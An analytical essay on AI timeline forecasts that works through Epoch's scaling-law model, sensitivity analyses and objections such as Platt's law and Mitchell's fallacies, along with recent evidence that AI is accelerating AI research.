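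Qureshi reverses these steps. She writes that the scaling law describes a human judge and that Epoch then adjusts the result to find what an ideal judge would need. In Epoch's paper, the law describes the ideal judge, and the slowdown adjusts the result for a human one. The companion post, Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (May 2024), gives the correct order. The order matters because in Epoch's model a less perceptive human judge means that TAI needs less compute, whereas Qureshi's version would imply that it needs more.

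### A worked example

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. DeepMind's estimates were A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

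Barnett and Besiroglu interpret the excess loss, L − E, as the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and about 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its excess loss is 0.08 + 0.16, or about 0.25. A judge who starts undecided is 90% sure once the evidence reaches the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. She stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence when she stops is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or 1.76. An ideal judge therefore needs 1.76 ÷ 0.25, about seven tokens, to recognise Chinchilla. A human judge, 53.1 times slower, needs about 380.

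For a forecast, the calculation runs in the opposite direction:

1. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. This is how long the model must fool a human judge.
2. Dividing by 53.1 gives about 105 tokens for an ideal judge.
3. The excess loss must therefore be no more than 1.76 ÷ 105, or about 0.017 per token.
4. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. The cheapest combination that reaches this loss has about 8 × 10¹³ parameters and 4 × 10¹⁶ training tokens.
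5. The total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The answer depends enormously on the slowdown. These figures use the same 5,600-token paper and Epoch's own range for the factor:

| Slowdown factor | Position in Epoch's range | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|
| 9.84 | 15th percentile | 10³⁶ |
| 53.1 | Median | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 290 | 85th percentile | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The reason is that excess loss falls very slowly as compute grows. Doubling the compute lengthens the text that can fool a judge by only about 11%, and making the text ten times longer takes about three million times the compute. Qureshi calls the relation between compute and k-performance "linear", as do Barnett and Besiroglu, whose graph shows it as close to a straight line. But both axes of the graph are logarithmic, and ten times the compute gives far less than ten times the text.

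The example also makes the data problem look more serious than Qureshi suggests, because 4 × 10¹⁶ tokens is about 30,000 times what Chinchilla used. She thinks a shortage of training data would probably change the forecast little if synthetic data or self-play can make up the difference.

### Can a judge of text recognise good science?

In *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, a blog post introducing the method, Barnett called it very speculative and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI. He still considered it better than the existing models, and criticised Cotra's for spreading its estimate of the compute required over more than 20 orders of magnitude.

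Readers doubted whether loss on internet text can measure scientific ability. One pointed out that developers have probably used most scientific papers already, so further training on other text might reduce the average loss without making a model better at science. Another, commenting on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the LessWrong copy of the post, objected that E is only the limit for one type of network, trained in one way on one set of data, and has no necessary connection with human ability. Barnett and Besiroglu accept that the law may not hold for scientific text. Epoch answers that similar laws hold for many kinds of data, which supports the general shape of the curve but not these particular numbers.

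Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, highlighted the assumption that a human judge always moves in the same direction as an ideal one, only more slowly. Real judges also get misled, and a paper can read well even if nobody ran the experiment it describes. Barnett replies that papers of genuinely high quality, without fraud, presumably come from a process that does all the steps of research. That is reasonable, but a judge who sees only the text can't check whether the measurements are real, and so can't establish that the papers meet this condition.

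### How far the date moves

Convergence Analysis tested how much Epoch's median of 2033 depends on its two least certain inputs, the slowdown and how long the AI must fool a judge. The slowdown ranges from 6.6 to 433 by default. A range of 5 to 100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2 to 5, which assumes that people are nearly ideal judges, moved it to 2076. Requiring the AI to fool a judge for ten times as long, or roughly ten papers instead of one, gave a median of 2057. Raising the slowdown or shortening the time made little difference, because the model accounts for the fact that training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP have not produced TAI.

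The scaling law was also unreliable. In April 2024, Epoch's researchers reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and found that DeepMind's equation didn't fit it. The equation implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used about 20. When Convergence Analysis put Epoch's corrected constants into a Python version of the forecast, the median moved from 2054 to 2044 and the compute required fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP. This version uses somewhat different assumptions from the one that gave 2033, so the ten-year shift indicates the effect of the correction, but neither date replaces 2033. In the worked example, the corrected constants reduce the compute required to about 10²⁹ FLOP and the training data to about 300 times Chinchilla's.

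Epoch's revisions have also moved the date. The default median was 2036 in an early version, 2033 when Qureshi wrote, and 2029 in the latest version on Epoch AI's site. The update log lists changes to the model but not the medians they produced. In July 2023 Epoch began to correct for the fact that its method gives an upper bound, which would lower the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in the example to about 3 × 10²⁹. In October it raised the expected growth in spending on training from 34–91% a year to 146–246%. Both changes should make the median earlier. In January 2024 Epoch stopped presenting the results as if TAI were certain to arrive by 2100, which should make the median later. Convergence Analysis still got 2033 in May 2024, after all three changes, so the logged changes don't account for the fall to 2029.

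Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran the early version with inputs from the XPT, keeping the compute requirement and changing only spending and the rate of algorithmic progress. The experts' figures moved the median from 2036 to 2052, and the superforecasters' moved it to 2065. Spending growth made the most difference. Experts expected about 6–20% a year, far below even Epoch's original range.

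Those forecasters had political and financial reasons for their views. One team noted in 2022 that Meta and Google were cutting costs and that "easy money" might be over. Another thought that rivalry between the United States and China, or an international project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, could push spending up. Neither model represents such events. Each run of Epoch's model picks a growth rate for spending and keeps to it until a ceiling takes effect, which leaves out sudden changes such as a panic among investors or a government cutting off the supply of chips. Such a shock could delay TAI by years even if the estimate of the compute required were right.

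The forecasters' own estimates are also much lower than those the model produces from their inputs. With the experts' figures, the model gives a 65% chance of TAI by 2070, but when Hadshar's co-authors asked the experts directly, the median answer was 16%. For superforecasters, the figures are 53% and 3.75%. The survey defined TAI as world GDP rising at least 15% above its previous record within a year. This is a demanding test, based on effects rather than capability, which explains some of the difference. The rest is presumably doubt that enough compute will produce TAI at all. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a similar mismatch for Cotra's model.

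### Do 2033 and 2052 agree?

The companion post described Epoch's median as "just two decades earlier" than Cotra's, and a reader objected to the word "just". Qureshi conceded that, to a planner, a world with TAI in the 2030s looks very different from one with TAI in the 2050s. But she argued that timelines could in principle be centuries long, and that two quite different methods had both put TAI within the next few decades. She added that the gap is less significant than it looks because reasonable changes to Epoch's inputs move its median by decades.

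If the median can move from 2033 to 2076 when one uncertain input changes, it could easily have landed much further from Cotra's, so its closeness to hers is weak evidence that either is right. The methods are also more alike than Qureshi suggests. They differ on how much compute TAI needs, but both then compare the answer with exponential growth in spending, hardware and algorithms. With growth that fast, even an enormous difference in required compute changes the date only modestly, so two models built this way would probably give dates within a few decades of each other even if both were badly wrong about what TAI requires.

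Hadshar's test suggests that the gap has more to do with growth assumptions than with how each model estimates the compute TAI requires. Slower growth alone was enough to move Epoch's median to 2052, the same as Cotra's. The two models therefore provide one conditional reason to expect TAI by mid-century, rather than two independent ones. If compute is the main thing missing and continues to grow at anything like recent rates, developers will pass most plausible thresholds within decades.

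### What later models changed

Tom Davidson's 2022 model kept the compute threshold but calculates investment and technical progress from the economic processes behind them, instead of treating growth as a set of separate trends. A commenter on Barnett's post entered 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP, the ends of Barnett's central range, into the model and got dates between about 2029 and 2044. When the commenter also doubled the assumed returns to software research, the range became 2027 to 2033.

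The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 bases its threshold on METR's measurements of the longest coding tasks that AI can complete, rather than on the brain or scientific papers. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The model extends the trend in these measurements to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, and allows AI to speed up the research that follows. Forecasters can check this trend against each new system, which is an advantage over a slowdown factor that nobody has measured. But they still have to decide how long a task AI must complete before it can replace a team of programmers, which is as much a matter of judgement as deciding whether one scientific paper is enough or ten.

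## The argument for preparing for short timelines and the objections to it

Qureshi never sets out her reasoning formally, but her survey for Convergence Analysis amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Most recent forecasts give TAI a 50% chance of arriving within a few decades, 10 to 40 years after 2024.
2. Many forecasters have moved their dates earlier since 2022.
3. If the scaling hypothesis is right, more computing power could produce TAI fairly soon.
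4. When the date is uncertain, being unprepared for early arrival is a worse mistake than preparing for it unnecessarily.

Qureshi concludes that the possibility that TAI will arrive early deserves serious research and real weight in planning. She doesn't claim that TAI will probably come soon, so an objection that only makes early arrival less likely may not refute her conclusion.

### Platt's law

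Platt's law is the observation that for decades people have predicted advanced AI in about 30 years, and have repeatedly been wrong. Yudkowsky cited it against Cotra's model, whose median of 2052 was 32 years away at the time. If people answer "30 years" when they don't know, the forecasts are similar because of a shared habit, and their similarity isn't evidence of when advanced AI will arrive.

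Qureshi found that over a third of the median dates she collected fall 20 to 40 years after the forecasters gave them. Seven of the 17 forecasts counted earlier (twelve current and five older or outdated) fall in this range: Müller and Bostrom's survey, AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 dates for HLMI, both groups of XPT experts, Karnofsky, and Cotra's model. Only four of these seven fall 25 to 35 years after they were made.

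The fit also depends on when people answered. Six of the ten forecasts from before 2023 are in the range, but only one of the seven from 2023 or later is. The later group includes two public polls and a company head, so the drop is partly due to who answered. But AI Impacts asked similar researchers similar questions in 2016 and 2022, and its date for HLMI barely moved, from 2061 to 2060. Under Platt's law, the 2022 date should have been 2067, six years later than the 2016 one.

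The historical record is also less damning than Platt's law suggests. Two of the best-known failed predictions were for much less than 30 years. Herbert Simon predicted 20 years in 1960, and Claude Shannon predicted 10 or 15 in 1961. Ray Kurzweil has kept the same date, 2029, since 1999. Nobody can yet score a 30-year forecast made after 1996. Platt's law is a good reason to give little weight to agreement among forecasts, but it is no reason to expect TAI later than the dates they give. Yudkowsky himself concluded only that timing is hard to predict, and his forecasts are for less than 30 years.

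### Copied opinions and distant thinking

An information cascade occurs when people follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence, so each new opinion adds less information than it seems to. Qureshi suggests that the British public may have adopted Metaculus' forecast and that the American public may have adopted the predictions of company heads, but she admits that this is extremely hard to check.

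Some of the dependence between the forecasts is easier to see. Cotra's personal forecast was originally close to her model's, and the XPT rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Many of those who changed their minds after 2022 were also reacting to the same few systems. This has a similar effect to copying, because those who read too much into ChatGPT all made the same mistake. The twelve current forecasts therefore provide less evidence than twelve independent ones would, though how much less is unknown.

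Hanson argues that when people think about the distant future, they do so in a "far mode" in which they trust simple theories too much and "neglect messy details". His objection draws on construal-level theory from social psychology, according to which people think about the near future in detail and the far future in the abstract. The AI Impacts surveys seem to support him, since researchers who had just considered particular jobs gave much later dates for full automation.

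Between 2012 and 2017, Hanson informally asked about 15 experts how much of the distance to human-level AI the field had covered. Extrapolating from their answers gives an estimate of 372 years. Qureshi gives this estimate little weight because the sample is small and the extrapolation uncertain. Hanson's objection to simple theories about the far future also applies to extending past progress at a constant pace, and to his own view that human-level AI is more than a century away, so it counts against confident late dates as much as early ones.

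### Earlier dates and past booms

Qureshi did not find the clear long-term trend towards earlier dates that she had hoped for, because the 2012–13 survey gave an earlier date than the 2023 one, though for an easier milestone. She relies instead on individual experts who changed their minds. Bengio had expected human-level AI to take "decades to centuries" and Hinton 20 to 50 years, before both shortened their estimates to 20 years or less. She found no notable expert who had recently moved far in the other direction.

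But forecasts would move earlier in any boom, including one that ends in disappointment. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes two such booms. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a simple neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. A 1969 book showed how little perceptrons could do, government reports in Britain and the United States were scathing about the field's prospects, and funding fell sharply. In the 1980s, companies invested in expert systems, which follow rules that specialists write down. These systems failed in unfamiliar situations because specialists also rely on common sense that they don't think to write down. When Mitchell finished her PhD in 1990, she was advised to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

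Hanson sees no difference in principle between those booms and the present one. Two "AI winters" are a small sample, though, and a winter only delays progress. The first lasted about a decade, and the second lasted until around 2010. Another winter as long as the second, starting in 2027, would rule out TAI by 2035 but not by 2064. There was also no sign of a new winter in 2026, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability.

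### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell thinks these booms recur because people misunderstand intelligence, and she identifies four mistakes.

The first is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. People described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as such steps. Mitchell repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. This objection was stronger when each system did one thing. A single model now completes paid projects in fields as different as architecture and data analysis, so its abilities are harder to call narrow, although they may still fall well short of general intelligence.

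The second fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. The opposite is often true. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which perfected perception and movement over a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent and shallow. Go is therefore a poor measure of progress, and charades, which requires acting and a sense of what others are thinking, might be a better one.

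The computer scientist Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that assume what a researcher still has to prove. He suggested that a programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. Benchmarks have the same problem. When a program beat people on a "reading comprehension" test, journalists wrote headlines saying that computers read better than humans, though the program may have learned only statistical shortcuts. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection because it measures whether a client would accept the work.

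Finally, Mitchell disputes the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought depends on the body and the emotions, and criticises a philosopher's estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match the brain. Cotra's model starts from this estimate, so the objection applies to it too. Qureshi replies that if intelligence needs a body, engineers could build one. Another reply is that TAI doesn't have to resemble human intelligence, since it is defined by its effects on society.

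Mitchell compares AI to alchemy because practitioners get results without a theory to explain them. If the comparison is right, nobody can justify much confidence about the timeline, including anyone who is sure that transformative AI will arrive by 2033. But Qureshi's argument for preparing requires only a modest probability that it arrives early, and ignorance doesn't rule that out.

### Are easy things still hard?

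The claim about easy and hard tasks is the simplest of the four to test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each group is based on a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam selects for easy tasks that AI models get wrong.

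The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Some drop is inevitable. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

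Moravec was right about where the remaining errors would be. But these questions were chosen because models failed them, and the best models now get nearly all of them right. Difficulty with easy tasks therefore looks like a weak reason to expect a long delay. Unreliability could still slow adoption, because few businesses would leave a system unsupervised if it were inconsistent on one in seven kinds of simple task. The exam also doesn't test physical movement, which Moravec considered as hard for machines as perception.

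Perception is not always easier for people than for models, either. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgement, including how a scene changes after a movement. People correctly answered 87.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 71.3% of questions that required comparing a distance with a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, respectively. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

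### When caution pays

Qureshi's last premise is that planners should "err slightly on the side of caution", because TAI arriving early would require quick action and substantial resources. She doesn't discuss the downsides of preparing for early arrival if TAI then came late.

Suppose that preparation prevents a loss of B if TAI comes early and wastes C if it comes late, and that the probability of early arrival is p. Preparing is worth it on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must be greater than C/(B + C). With C set at 1:

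| Loss prevented if TAI comes early | Waste if TAI comes late | Preparing pays if early arrival is likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 999 | 1 | 0.1% |

Qureshi counts people as taking short timelines seriously if they give them a probability above 5 or 10%. At 5%, preparation must prevent at least 19 times as much loss as it might waste, and at 10%, at least nine times as much. B includes only the loss that preparation would prevent, so believing that TAI could kill everyone isn't enough to show that B is that large. If the loss from the disaster would be 1,000 times what preparation might waste, and preparation makes the disaster one percentage point less likely, B is 10 times the possible waste. Preparing is then worthwhile only if the probability of early arrival is above about 9%.

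The waste may also be larger than it looks. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* suggests that if AGI is less than five years away, ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work may no longer be effective. A group that abandoned this work for that reason would be much worse off without it if TAI arrived in 2045.

If B is in the hundreds, however, even the superforecasters' 1% chance of AGI by 2030 would be enough to justify preparing, so the forecasts hardly matter and the first three premises are almost redundant. The same reasoning could also justify spending on many other unlikely disasters. The premise is most convincing for moderate spending on measures that work, especially those that would also be useful if TAI came late.

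### What counts as short

Qureshi first uses "short" for timelines of up to about 15 years. Near the end of the report, she widens the term to cover, very loosely, the lower end of the 40-year range, because sceptics such as Hanson would also reject a forecast of 25 or 35 years. In her follow-up report, "short" means by 2035, then ten years away.

The evidence and the conclusion can use different meanings of "short timelines". If most median estimates fall within 40 years, it is reasonable to expect TAI within 40 years, but urgent preparation requires a reason to take seriously the possibility of TAI in the next 10 or 15 years. Of the twelve current medians, only four are clearly before 2036.

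The argument still holds if it uses the probabilities that forecasters give to early dates instead of their medians. Two of the twelve forecasts are public polls, and nine of the other ten imply at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The exception is the superforecasters' forecast, which gives about 7% on a straight line between their answers for 2030 and 2050. Even forecasters with late medians therefore mostly meet Qureshi's threshold of 5 or 10%. This argument is better than the one from clustering because it only requires forecasters to agree that early arrival is possible.

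### AI that speeds up AI research

Qureshi's survey barely covers AI improving AI, which could bring TAI early even if computing power stopped growing. The reader who thought Cotra had overestimated the brain's computation raised this on LessWrong, arguing that the field needs better algorithms more than it needs hardware or data. This reader guessed that a model at about the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6 could find such algorithms within a year. Another commenter accepted the general argument but not the predicted speed.

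Qureshi took up the subject in Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, published in February 2025. It examines two mechanisms, compute scaling and "recursive improvement", in which improvements to AI make further improvements easier. Recursive improvement is direct when AI systems do the research, and each generation helps to build a better one. It is indirect when the feedback runs through society, for example when companies reinvest their profits from AI. Five of its seven scenarios for TAI by 2035 combine these mechanisms in different ways:

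| Scenario | Does compute scaling stall? | What produces TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Compute scaling alone |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Indirect feedback, such as reinvested profits |
| New Spark | Yes | AI researchers keep up the current pace |
| New Engine | Yes | AI researchers increase the pace |
| Dual Engine | No | Compute scaling and AI researchers together |

In the other two, developers switch to a new approach to AI. Sceptics reply that data, money or electricity will run short, and that research gets harder once the easy improvements are gone. Qureshi accepts that these objections cast doubt on long-lasting exponential growth. But she thinks that if AI systems start doing most of the research within a few years, even modest gains from this would probably be enough to reach TAI by 2035.

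Qureshi also argues that having several plausible routes strengthens the case for short timelines. One reader asked whether seven plausible scenarios together make a likely outcome. The scenarios are roughly mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added, but the total depends on how likely each one is. Seven scenarios at 1% each total 7%, while seven at 10% each total 70%. Dividing the routes into more detailed scenarios would increase their number without making TAI more likely. Qureshi replied that she had tried to build a quantitative model but left it out because small changes in its inputs changed the results wildly.

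The METR estimate behind the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts now provides some direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

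METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Progress would then be about 60% faster than it would be without AI. This figure is rough and covers only well-specified tasks. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

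According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. That fits the LessWrong reader's view that progress can come from better algorithms, but it doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a "naive extrapolation" that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. One year of faster progress is too little to support this, because it could be either a single jump in pace or the start of a sustained acceleration.

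Even so, METR's finding strengthens Qureshi's case more than another survey would, because it is based on measurements inside a company and concerns a mechanism that her original argument didn't depend on. It also suggests that planners may get little warning. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

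### What others did with the work

There is little evidence that anyone outside Convergence Analysis used the timelines survey. The organisation's impact review for 2024 lists outside users for several of its governance reports but none for this one. A 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post about transformative AI and wild animals links to the survey.

The wider scenario program had more visible effects. In October 2024, Convergence Analysis, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought 25 experts to Boston for Threshold 2030, a conference on the economics of short timelines. Convergence Analysis also founded a network of more than 30 scenario researchers. The European think tank CFG took part in the network while writing *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, and sought feedback from the program. The nine core parameters in CFG's scenarios include whether AI can make the whole process of AI research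 at least three times faster, but not a date for TAI.
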